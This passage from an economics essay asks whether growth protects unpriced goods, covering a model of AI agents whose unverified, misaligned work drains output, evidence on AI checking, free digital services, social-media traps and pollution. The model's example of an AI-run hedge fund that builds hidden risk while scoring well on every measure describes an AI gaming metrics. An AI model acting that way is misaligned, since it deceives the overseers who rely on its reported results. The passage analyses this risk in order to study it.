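The historical record supports Hanson. Ben Garfinkel, whose objection Carlier and Davidson record, pointed out that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimized them harder, while life has kept getting better. The mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a powerful optimization method, in the late 1940s and once used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Over the following decades, people used computers for the problems they wanted to solve and continued to care about love, honor and justice.

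But the algorithm only made recommendations, and Dantzig could see at a glance that they were absurd. He would have been much worse off with a system that bought and cooked the food itself and whose mistakes showed up as illness twenty years later. The historical record is strong evidence about tools whose results people can check before acting on them, so how far it applies to AI depends on whether people can keep checking AI's results in the same way.

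### A model in which checking is scarce

Catalini and colleagues build their model of an AI economy around this question. They call the unverified, misaligned part of the agents' work the leak, X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the agents' work, τ is their alignment, and s is the share of the work that can be verified. They derive s and τ from two costs.

Tasks are ranked from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Firms automate the task once this cost is below the wage, w. At a wage of 1, raising K from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the automated share of tasks from 30 to 60 percent. Once K passes 1 at that wage, machines do every task more cheaply than people.

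Checking a task costs wt/S, where t is the time it takes to discover a mistake and S is the experience of the people checking. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in young companies may wait years to learn of a bad decision. People check a task only if the cost is below some budget, B, so they don't check tasks with a delay longer than BS/w, a limit that does not depend directly on computing power.

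The *measurability gap*, Δm, is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. It widens as K rises, and two feedbacks worsen the problem. First, alignment erodes in proportion to the gap while human oversight restores it, so alignment settles at τ = T/(T + ηΔm), where T is the share of human time spent on oversight and η is how sensitive the agents are to neglect. If T is 0.1 and η is 1, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers τ from 0.5 to 0.2. Second, automation removes the junior work that gives people experience, so S falls and checking becomes more expensive. As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

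In the model, the capital stock, G, changes each year by Y − C − X − δG, where Y is output, C is consumption, X is the real resources that misdirected AI work uses, and δG is wear and tear. Catalini and colleagues compare X to a predator because it competes with consumption and investment for the same surplus. One of their examples is an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by building up hidden risk. The fund looks excellent on every measure until the risk materializes, and in the meantime it counts towards GDP.

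### When does more AI leave people with less?

In this model, output has diminishing returns to the agents' work because production also needs human judgment, which is scarce. But for given values of τ and s, the leak is proportional to the agents' work, so twice as much work means twice as much misdirected work.

Suppose output is 20 times the square root of the agents' work, people can verify half of that work, and τ is 0.6. The leak is then a fifth of the agents' work. The table compares this case with Hanson's, in which losses stay at a tenth of output. The numbers are illustrative and come from neither source.

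| Agents' work | Output | Left for people if losses are a tenth of output | Left for people if losses are a fifth of agents' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 0 |

Output rises with each row of the table. What people have left (the last column) rises to 500 and then falls to zero, even though the agents are as well aligned at the end as at the start.

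Catalini and colleagues call the bad outcome the *Hollow Economy* and the good one the *Augmented Economy*. The boundary between them is a critical level of alignment, 1 − αYs/[M(1 − s)], where M is the work that people and verified agents do on measurable tasks and α is the weight of that work in effective labor. Below this level, each extra agent wastes more than it contributes. If α is 0.5 and agents do nearly all the measurable work, the critical level in the example is below zero in the first row, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Agents with an alignment τ of 0.6 are therefore a net benefit in the first row and a net loss in the third. (The formula omits a factor that follows from the paper's own production function and would make the critical level somewhat higher.) Firms have no reason to stop adding agents at the boundary, because they pay only for the agents and any legal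 liability, and others bear the rest of the leak.

If capital and agents' work both grow at a rate g, while τ, s and human oversight stay constant, the published equations imply that the leak grows faster than output unless productivity grows faster than (1 − α)(1 − φ)g, where φ is the weight of capital in production. With α at 0.5, φ at 0.3 and growth of 30 percent a year, productivity would have to rise by more than 10 percent a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained. The leak also stops outgrowing output if the misdirected share of agents' work shrinks at the same pace. Hanson's proportional losses are possible in this model, but they require continual improvement in alignment, checking or productivity.

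The model's weakest assumption is that each unit of misdirected work causes a loss of one unit of output, however many agents there are, yet Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of execution to fall towards zero. If the loss per misdirected unit fell from 1 to 0.1 as the agents' work grew a hundredfold, the total loss in the last row would be 200 instead of 2,000, and people would keep 1,800, as Hanson would predict. Such a fall is plausible for simple waste, such as reports nobody needed, but much less plausible for damage. A hidden flaw in the software that runs a power grid does the same harm however cheaply an agent wrote it. Losses are therefore most likely to outgrow output where agents control things that can break.

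### Is checking limited by human time?

The answer depends partly on definitions. When people automate a check, for instance by writing a test that software has to pass, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check as execution. The checks that still need a person are then limited by human time by definition, and what matters is how quickly this remainder shrinks. They accept that in some fields, such as protein folding and mathematical proof, confirming an answer is far easier than finding it.

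AI systems could also check one another, at a cost that falls with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap, because a checker that resembles the agent will share its blind spots. They model this by multiplying the drift in alignment by a penalty, which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not measure. The size of the penalty matters because, if AI checking actually narrowed the gap to a tenth of its former width, drift would still fall unless the penalty was above 10. Checkers that developers build and train differently from the agents should have a lower penalty.

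The delay, t, depends little on how much human time is available. No checker, human or machine, can observe today how a ten-year investment will turn out. Better forecasting would help, but this part of the bottleneck could outlast the shortage of human experts.

Recent evidence suggests that AI models are getting better at judgment but are still worse at it than at carrying out tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. The new results include much longer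 and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on hard-to-score tasks, but Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and judging arguments are much of what a checker does, so these results fit a widening gap between execution and judgment better than a closing one.

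A strict human limit should also slow AI research, but no slowdown is visible so far. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. These findings count against a hard cap on what AI can do without more human checkers. They are weaker evidence about the leak, because the estimate relies on benchmark scores, which could rise while unmeasured qualities got worse. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

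The Remote Labor Index comes closer to capturing unmeasured quality. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

As agents get better at such projects, the demand for checking may rise before it falls. At a 2.5 percent success rate, hardly any client would use an agent. If agents succeeded on 40 percent of projects, using one would make sense for many clients, but they would have to inspect every result to find the good ones. Even careful evaluators can't see a flaw in a finished project if it will only appear years after delivery.

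## Does growth also create value that the accounts miss?

Comparing losses with output assumes that output captures what people gain, but GDP leaves out much of it. GDP counts what people buy, and web searches, maps, encyclopedias and messages to relatives abroad are now mostly free. These services spread as economies grew, although no government that aimed at GDP was aiming at them. They are therefore a good test of the growth objection's more hopeful claim that omitted attributes can rise along with counted ones.

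### A price of zero

GDP adds up the final goods and services an economy produces, each at its market price. A free service has a price of zero, so it contributes nothing however many people use it. If the service carries advertising, GDP captures a little of its value through the prices of the advertised products. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, regardless of how much those people value the page it appears on, and Wikipedia has no advertising at all. In official statistics, the information sector made up about 4 to 5 percent of US GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier.

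GDP misses *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) gives the example of someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70, a surplus of $30. Suppose two more people, who would have paid up to $90 and $75, also buy a pair for $70. The total surplus is then $55, and sales are $210. If the shoes became free, the surplus would rise to $265 and recorded sales would fall to zero.

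A change that makes people better off can even lower GDP. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) shows this with cameras and phones. To put numbers on the example, suppose a camera costs $200 and is worth $300 to its owner, and a phone costs $150 and is worth $250. Someone who buys both gets a surplus of $200 and adds $350 to GDP. If next year's $150 phone includes an equally good camera, the surplus doubles to $400 and the contribution to GDP drops to $150. Statisticians can correct for this by treating a better phone at the same price as a cheaper phone, but US statisticians began doing so only in January 2018.

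### What would people accept to go without?

Economists can't infer the value of a free service from sales, so the 2019 experiments offered people money to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers recruited a representative sample of 2,885 US Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017. They asked each person to make one choice between keeping Facebook and leaving it for a month in return for a set sum, which varied from $1 to $1,000. The researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 respondents, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

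The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 53,166 people, found a median of $31.95.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers used short online surveys, with about 65,000 answers, to estimate how much money people would want in exchange for losing a whole category of service, such as all search engines, for a year. The median amounts for 2017 were $17,530 for search, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for social media. No one actually gave up a service or received money.

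In a European laboratory study, again with real choices, students wanted a median of €536 to go a month without WhatsApp and €59 to go without digital maps. The median for Twitter was zero. In interviews, the students said they used WhatsApp to organize their lives with family, friends and classmates. The €536 is what they wanted for losing WhatsApp while everyone else kept it.

### Adding the surplus to GDP

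GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) extends GDP to include these benefits. In the simplest version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the median value of Facebook over the two summers, about $506 a year, by 202 million US users. This adds $102 billion to a 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. Measured this way, the economy grew by 29.50 percent between 2003 and 2017 instead of 28.82 percent, a difference of 0.05 percentage points a year.

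A second version measures how much people gained from the arrival of Facebook, which did not exist in 2003. It requires the price at which no one would have wanted Facebook, which nobody has observed. The preferred estimate of that price adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Other estimates put average annual growth anywhere from 1.84 to 2.20 percent, against 1.83 percent for ordinary GDP, so the result depends heavily on the guess about the price. In the same research, improvements in smartphones add a further 0.63 points a year.

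Generative AI is the newest example of value that the accounts miss. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each American user surveyed in March one amount between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. The average value was $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The figure for July 2026 was $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came entirely from new users. For comparison, consumers worldwide paid the providers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

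Half of the users in the March survey would have given up the tools for about $11.40, while 12 percent refused even $500. If we count each of those who refused at $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The average is the right number in principle, because a total should include people who value a service highly, but it depends on the answers that are hardest to believe. The GDP-B calculation for Facebook used the median for this reason. Doing the same for generative AI would give about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion.

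### How far to trust the numbers

The AI surveys and the category surveys are hypothetical, so respondents face no consequences for their answers and may name any figure they like. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the bias is probably similar in each wave, which makes the changes between waves more reliable than the levels. That is reasonable over a few months, but most of the argument about growth concerns levels, such as whether free services are worth 0.1% or 10% of GDP.

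A harder problem is that people demand far more to give something up (their willingness to accept) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay). Economists normally use willingness to accept for things people already have, and all the figures above are measured this way. The gap can be enormous for free digital services, partly because people resent the idea of paying for them.

In another exercise in the 2019 research, people repeatedly picked the best and worst from lists of possible losses, some of which were cuts in salary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider these choices closer to willingness to pay. On average, respondents ranked a year without search engines as less bad than earning $1,000 less, although the median respondent in the surveys had wanted $17,530 to give up search for a year. The two methods rank the services in a similar order, but their estimates of what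 search is worth differ by a factor of at least 17.

This uncertainty also affects an older dispute about how much of the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 was real. Some economists suspected that it was partly an illusion because the gains had moved into free services. The economist Chad Syverson argued against this in 2017. He calculated that without the slowdown, annual output would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015, far more than any published estimate of the surplus from internet services. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much digital technology they made or used.

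The Facebook estimate fits Syverson's argument, because $102 billion is about a thirtieth of $3 trillion. The search estimate would overturn his argument if taken literally, because $17,530 for each of 200 million people is about $3.5 trillion. At less than $1,000 each, the total is under $200 billion. Even a huge surplus would explain the slowdown only if it had started growing faster around 2004, and earlier accounts missed the value of radio and television too. Free services have probably made people better off than GDP indicates, but they don't account for two decades of slow growth.

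### Can the missing part be negative?

All these experiments rely on people knowing what a service does for them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it and verified that they had. According to Stanford Magazine, the participants used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it, so the trial left out people too attached to Facebook to give it up.

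People who left Facebook spent less time online, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. Many still used Facebook less after the trial ended. They also valued it less. *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that the amount they would accept to stay off it fell by 14 percent.

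A 14 percent fall leaves most of the surplus intact, and an early summary by Allcott and colleagues still described it as substantial. Some of what people value in a service, such as knowing the news, may also not improve their mood. So the trial shows that users somewhat overestimate Facebook's value to them. It doesn't show that they would be better off without it, and it couldn't test what would happen if everyone left, because the participants' friends stayed.

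Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report an experiment on that question with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, which is the usual measure of surplus. They then asked the same question, but supposing that other participants at the university would also receive an offer to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants on their campus, including themselves, to leave together.

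| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves, others stay | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| User leaves, others also get an offer to leave | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| Everyone leaves: average among users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves: average among users and nonusers | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The sign changes between the second row and the third. The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit. The results differ because the usual measure compares using the platform with being the only person who doesn't. Suppose a student's social life is worth 100 before a platform exists. Once everyone else has joined, it is worth 40 if the student stays off and 90 if the student joins. The student joins and would demand 50 to leave, so the surplus appears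 to be 50, but the student is 10 worse off than before the platform existed. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and GDP-B would record a gain.

The students' explanations fit this account. Among those who used a platform they wished didn't exist, 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where being the only person without the product carries no social penalty, and found no trap. Only 5 percent of respondents would have preferred a world without the apps. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies produced the social media result.

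When asked about a month's break shared by their whole campus, about 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the order was reversed, at 46 and 57 percent. Some people may want a shared month off TikTok without wanting it gone for good. The break would happen only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, and *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt about whether the break would happen probably hid some of the effect. College students may also depend on these platforms more than other people do.

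The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, and the loss may be smaller or absent among older users. But the experiment shows that a product can have a large positive surplus, measured in the standard way with real money, even when its average user would pay to be rid of it.

### Losing work that people enjoy

Growth can also remove something valuable that never had a price. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for small computer games across three studies with 1,025 participants. The makers improved a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds. For other games, an AI came up with the improvements itself from one general prompt, without trying the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play the improved game instead of the plain one.

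In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for games designed by people. The AI also beat professionals from creative industries, by a smaller margin. The human designers had expected to beat the AI. Telling buyers whether a person or the AI had designed a game made no detectable difference, although they remembered what they had been told.

Nearly 88 percent of them had also enjoyed designing their game at least moderately, and 81 percent were at least moderately proud of it. Before they began, 92 percent were willing to pay to do the task instead of skipping it, and the average amount was $0.41. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that if AI took over this work, GDP would reflect the better games and lower costs but not the lost satisfaction of making them.

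This is an inference, because no one in the experiment lost a job. The $0.41 also includes the money makers expected to earn, so we can't tell how much the enjoyment alone was worth or whether it exceeded the buyers' gain of ten cents. A displaced designer could still make games as a hobby, and might have more time for it in a richer society. But 81 percent of the makers would have paid to put their game on a public website, which suggests they also wanted an audience. Makers who had watched the AI at work took slightly less pride in their next game, even though buyers rated it more creative.

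### Why does an untargeted good rise?

Search and maps became valuable to users although the companies behind them were pursuing revenue. A search engine that gives poor results loses its users, and then its advertisers, so the company has to provide surplus to users to earn anything. Its need for users protects the quality of the results, much as a factory's need for clean water protects the forest that filters it. The same logic helps explain why producers capture so little of the gains from innovation, about 2 percent according to an estimate cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. For such goods, Cowen is right that wealth brings other values with it.

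Yet a company that counts users or hours of use can raise the count just as well by making life without its service worse as by making the service better. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life without their products worse, and give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone. A stronger optimizer would look for both ways to raise the count and prefer whichever was easier, especially since growth can't add hours to users' days. The pleasure of making games depended on something else, the need for human designers, and better AI removes that need altogether.

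The record of free services therefore supports the growth objection, but only for goods that someone pursuing the proxy still has to provide. It is too early to say whether AI tools will remain among them. Almost half of the users in the March survey used AI at work, where a person who gives it up alone may fall behind colleagues who keep it. Some of the $183 billion could reflect people's wish to avoid this. The surveys can't separate that part from the rest, because the questions covered only the payment people would accept to stop using AI by themselves, not what they would accept if everyone stopped.

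## Do people who grow richer pay to protect what has no price?

Search engines improved because the companies behind them needed users. Few companies need quiet streets or clean rivers in the same way, so if these goods improve, it will most likely be because the people who enjoy them demand it. An optimizer may ignore such *amenities*, the unpriced or underpriced goods that make life better, but people with growing incomes can buy thicker windows, move to a quieter street, donate to a group that restores rivers, or vote for stricter noise limits.

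Such demand can bring an omitted attribute into the proxy. A developer who cares only about profit will leave space for a park if buyers pay enough extra for homes beside it. The exchange behind Theorem 1 then fails because removing the park would lower profit. How well growth protects amenities therefore depends on how strongly demand for them rises with income and on whether people can turn that demand into a payment or a rule.

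### Income effects and substitution effects

Growth changes people's incomes and the prices they face. The *income effect* is the extra amount people buy because they have more money. The *substitution effect* is their shift away from things that have become more expensive relative to the alternatives.

Suppose someone earns $50,000 and always spends a tenth of their income on an amenity. At $500 a unit, they buy ten units. If their income and the price both rise tenfold, they still buy ten. If their income rises tenfold but the price only triples, they buy 33 units, or 3.3 times as many.

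The share of income that people spend on an amenity can vary. Economists describe how demand responds with two measures. The *income elasticity* is the percentage change in demand when income rises by one percent, and the *price elasticity* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent. Both are 1 in the example. If the price elasticity were 0.5 instead, a person whose income and price both rose tenfold would have 3.2 times as much of the amenity. If it were 2, the person would have a tenth of the original amount. A society can therefore grow richer and have less of something everyone enjoys, even without a misdirected optimizer.

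A higher wage raises both a worker's income and the price of free time, because an hour off costs an hour's pay. Extra income from shares makes free time easier to afford without raising its price.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained why the price of many services keeps pace with income. Suppose factory workers learn to make ten times as many phones an hour and their pay rises tenfold. Hospitals have to raise nurses' pay by about as much, or the nurses will leave for the factories. If each nurse still looks after the same number of patients, an hour of care now costs ten times as many phones. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects any sector where productivity grows slowly.

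When the price of care rises as fast as income, patients who spend a constant share of their income on care get no more of it, however productive the phone factories become. For the price to triple instead of rising tenfold, hospitals must become 3.3 times as productive. Higher factory productivity still makes more care possible, because a tenth of the workers can now make the old number of phones and the rest could become nurses. But that will happen only if people choose to spend a larger share of their income on care.

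A study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes the pattern that Baumol's account predicts. Education and health care have become more expensive, while home appliances and telecommunications have become much cheaper. It also identifies sectors whose price increases the account does not explain. If AI mainly speeds up tasks that people can measure, as Catalini and colleagues expect, the cost disease will get worse for everything else. An AI that halved the cost of restoring a wetland would do more for wetlands than one that cut the cost of films by 90 percent.

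### The price of avoiding death

Safety at work has no market of its own, but workers put a price on it when they choose between jobs. In *The Rising Price of Non-Market Goods*, Costa and Kahn used US census data to estimate how much more young men earned in industries with higher death rates, after allowing for age, education and other differences. If workers want $740 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $7.4 million for each additional death expected. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. Costa and Kahn's estimate of it rose from about $1.4 million in 1940 to $7.4 million in 1980, both in 2002 dollars.

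Jobs also became much safer in those years. If safety had increased only because it was cheaper to provide, its price should have fallen. Its price rose instead, which suggests that workers wanted more of it. Costa and Kahn put the income elasticity of the value of life at 1.7, which means that when income doubles, the payment people want for a given risk more than triples. But the figure rests on estimates for just five years, and anything else that changed steadily between 1940 and 1980 could explain part of it.

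Governments have usually assumed a lower elasticity. According to Costa and Kahn, the US Environmental Protection Agency treated the value of life as constant, which implies an elasticity of zero. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) reports that a British department used to raise its estimates of the health damage from pollution by 2 percent a year to match expected income growth, which implies an elasticity of 1.

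Mortality in the United States fell less than half as fast between 1980 and 2000 as between 1940 and 1960. Which decline was worth more depends on how lives are valued. If every life counts at its 1980 value, the earlier decline was worth 2.7 times as much per year as the later one. If lives instead count at the value people placed on them at the time, the later decline was worth 1.7 times as much.

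*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) explains why the value of life might grow faster than income. A third car adds little to a person's life, but another year to enjoy everything they already own adds a lot. For example, suppose a year in which someone consumes c units is worth 4 − 1/c units of utility. At a consumption of 1, the year is worth 3 and extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1 per unit, so the person values a year of life at 3 units of consumption. At a consumption of 2, the year is worth 3.5 but the rate drops to 0.25, so doubling consumption has raised the value of a year almost fivefold, to 14 units.

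Health spending fits this prediction. *Life and Growth*, Jones's later summary of the research, reports that US health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent. The share also rose in every country with data in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Hall and Jones projected that the US share would reach 33 percent by mid-century.

This is the growing share that people need to overcome Baumol's cost disease. But the share could also grow just because the disease made people pay more for the same care, so spending is poor evidence of how much health they got. Health is also an easy case because patients receive most of the benefit of their own treatment, whereas someone who pays to clean a river shares the benefit with everyone downstream.

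### Paying through the housing market

People can pay for better weather indirectly, through the price of a house. Costa and Kahn compared home prices across US metropolitan areas with different temperatures and rainfall. The extra housing cost of having San Francisco's climate instead of Chicago's rose from $1,288 a year per household in 1970 to $7,547 in 1990, both in 1990 dollars. Part of the increase may have been temporary, since the premium for a warmer January had halved by 1999. Costa and Kahn also assumed that climate was unrelated to crime and pollution, which affect house prices too.

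Bieri, Kuminoff and Pope estimate that Americans' implicit spending on local amenities, which are not sold directly, came to $562 billion in 2000, equal to 8 percent of consumer spending.

Yet people who move to a pleasant place may not increase the total supply of pleasant surroundings. The amount of land with San Francisco's climate is fixed, so the higher price only determined who lived there. But demand can increase the supply of amenities that people can create. A town that plants trees can attract residents and collect more property tax, so even a mayor who cares only about revenue has a reason to plant them.

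### Willingness to pay for ecosystems

A remote forest has little effect on house prices, so economists ask people what they would pay to protect it. Drupp and colleagues gathered 735 average answers about *ecosystem services*, the benefits people get from nature, such as flood protection and scenery. The answers came from 396 studies in 74 countries and were paired with the respondents' average incomes. After adjusting for differences between surveys, they estimated an income elasticity of 0.59 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72). People with ten times the income would therefore pay about 3.9 times as much for the same improvement, a smaller share of their income.

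The elasticity varied widely around the average. It was 0.28 in Asia and 0.82 in Europe. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest incomes it was 0.67, and in the quarter with the highest it was 1.91. This could mean that demand for nature rises faster with income once people are rich, but the estimate for the richest quarter is imprecise, and the halves above and below the median income had almost the same elasticity. The questions were also hypothetical. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on sums mentioned in the surveys, which would make income seem to matter less than it does.

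In the model, the value of ecosystem services relative to market goods rises at a rate equal to the elasticity times the gap between the growth rates of market goods and ecosystem services. From 1993 to 2016, global GDP per person grew by 1.82 percent a year while ecosystem services shrank by 1.01 percent a year. Multiplying this gap of 2.83 points by the elasticity of 0.59 gives a rise in relative value of about 1.7 percent a year. Over the period, people became about one and a half times as rich and, by these estimates, willing to pay more for nature, yet ecosystem services declined by about a fifth. That figure is rough because it gives equal weight to forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and the warming still allowed under a 2-degree limit, but greater willingness to pay clearly did not stop the losses.

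An elasticity of 0.59 offers some support for the growth objection. In the utility function that Drupp and colleagues use, it implies that enough market goods could make up for losing ecosystem services altogether, much as enough happiness makes up for the loss of beauty in Neth's example. But the surveys asked about limited changes, and when a survey covered several sizes of change, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest. The amount people would pay to clean up one lake is weak evidence of how much compensation they would accept for losing every lake.

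In another version of the model, people need a minimum amount of a service. With the same growth rates, the service's relative value would rise by 2.3 percent a year when the supply was twice the minimum, and by 7.6 percent a year when it was only a tenth above it. People would then value the service most just before they lost it, and would have little time left to act.

### The environmental Kuznets curve

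Cleaning the air over a city usually takes laws, since house purchases and donations can do little about it. Economists have spent more than thirty years studying whether growth brings such laws. Much of the debate concerns the *environmental Kuznets curve*, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country develops, peaks at some level of income and then falls. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality in 1955.

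Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger introduced the idea that pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow in a 1991 study of the planned free trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Critics feared that growth would make Mexico dirtier. Grossman and Krueger compared air quality in cities around the world and found that sulfur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, close to Mexico's income at the time. In 1995 they extended the work to 14 measures of air and water quality. Twelve followed the same pattern, and most of the turning points came below $8,000.

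Some economists recommended growth as an environmental policy. Wilfred Beckerman argued in 1992 that getting rich was the best, and probably the only, way for most countries to have a decent environment. Torras and Boyce (1998) called this kind of inference incautious because it encourages governments to treat pollution as a phase that growth will end.

### Why might pollution rise and then fall?

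James Andreoni and Arik Levinson proposed an explanation in 2001 that doesn't depend on changes in laws or tastes. In their model, consumption causes pollution, and people can spend money to clean it up. In one version, pollution equals C − C × E, where C is consumption and E is spending on cleaning. Someone who dislikes a unit of pollution as much as they like a unit of consumption will split their income, M, equally between consumption and cleaning. Pollution is then M/2 − M²/4, which rises until income reaches 1, then falls to zero at an income of 2.

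The curve of pollution against income turns down because cleaning has increasing returns. Doubling both consumption and cleaning effort removes four times as much pollution, much as a filter on a large chimney can be cheaper per ton of smoke than filters on many small ones. If doubling both removed only twice as much, pollution would stay a constant share of income and keep rising as income grew. The curve's shape therefore depends on the technology for removing each pollutant.

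Nancy Stokey's 1998 model relies on an income threshold instead. Below it, a country uses the cheapest and dirtiest methods available, so pollution rises with output. Above it, people start paying for cleaner methods, and pollution falls if the value they get from extra consumption falls quickly enough. The proxy that gave beauty a very small weight had a similar threshold. But as Stern (2015) points out in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, poor countries do adopt environmental policies, so a strict threshold doesn't match the evidence.

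Stern describes a more general condition. Let σ measure how easily other inputs can replace pollution in production, and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growth raises pollution if 1/σ is greater than η and lowers it if 1/σ is less than η. If η is 2, for example, pollution falls when σ is 1 and rises when σ is 0.25. Pollution can rise and then fall only if σ or η, or both, change as the country gets richer.

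Like most models of this type, this one assumes that polluters pay the full social cost of their emissions, which Stern finds implausible. The assumption is also poorly suited to studying omitted attributes, because a profit-seeking optimizer's objective already includes any good that is correctly priced.

### Stern's statistical criticism

The usual test of the environmental Kuznets curve regresses the logarithm of pollution on the logarithm of income and its square, using data from many countries and years. Stern lists several problems with this test, one of which is that income and emissions both drift over time, and two unrelated series that drift can appear to be related. When two researchers generated such series at random, they found an apparent environmental Kuznets curve in 40 percent of cases.

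Results also depend on which countries the sample includes. Stern and a colleague found that sulfur dioxide emissions peaked at an income of $9,000 when they used data from OECD members alone, but above $100,000 when they included a wider range of countries. In 2002, another team reexamined an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found that reasonable changes to the method could shift the turning points or make them disappear. More recently, two economists claimed conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide, but the average turning point in their sample was an income of $378,000, so almost nobody would ever have reached the downward part.

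Stern prefers to compare growth rates over several decades, which avoids much of the problem with drifting series. This method gives very different results for different pollutants:

| Pollutant | Rise for each 1 percent of growth, at average income | Income at the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles in the air | about 0 percent | $7,018 |
| Sulfur dioxide emissions | 0.85 percent | $101,000 |
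| Carbon dioxide emissions | 0.89 percent | $2.6 million |

All three turning points are imprecise, and the one for carbon dioxide has a standard error of $9.2 million. But the contrast between particles and emissions is clear, and it comes partly from what researchers measure. As countries develop, factories and people tend to move out of crowded city centers, so the air in a city can improve while the country's total emissions are still rising.

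Stern's results also show that pollution can fall in rich countries without a turning point. With no growth, sulfur dioxide emissions in an average country would fall by about 1 percent a year as cleaner methods spread. Each percentage point of growth adds about 0.85 points to that rate, so emissions fall slightly if the economy grows by 1 percent a year and rise by more than 3 percent a year if it grows by 5 percent. If the same relationship held at 20 percent growth, which is far outside the data, emissions would rise by about 16 percent a year. Slow growth gives rich countries time to clean up, and they could lose that advantage if AI made growth much faster.

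### The newest evidence on carbon dioxide

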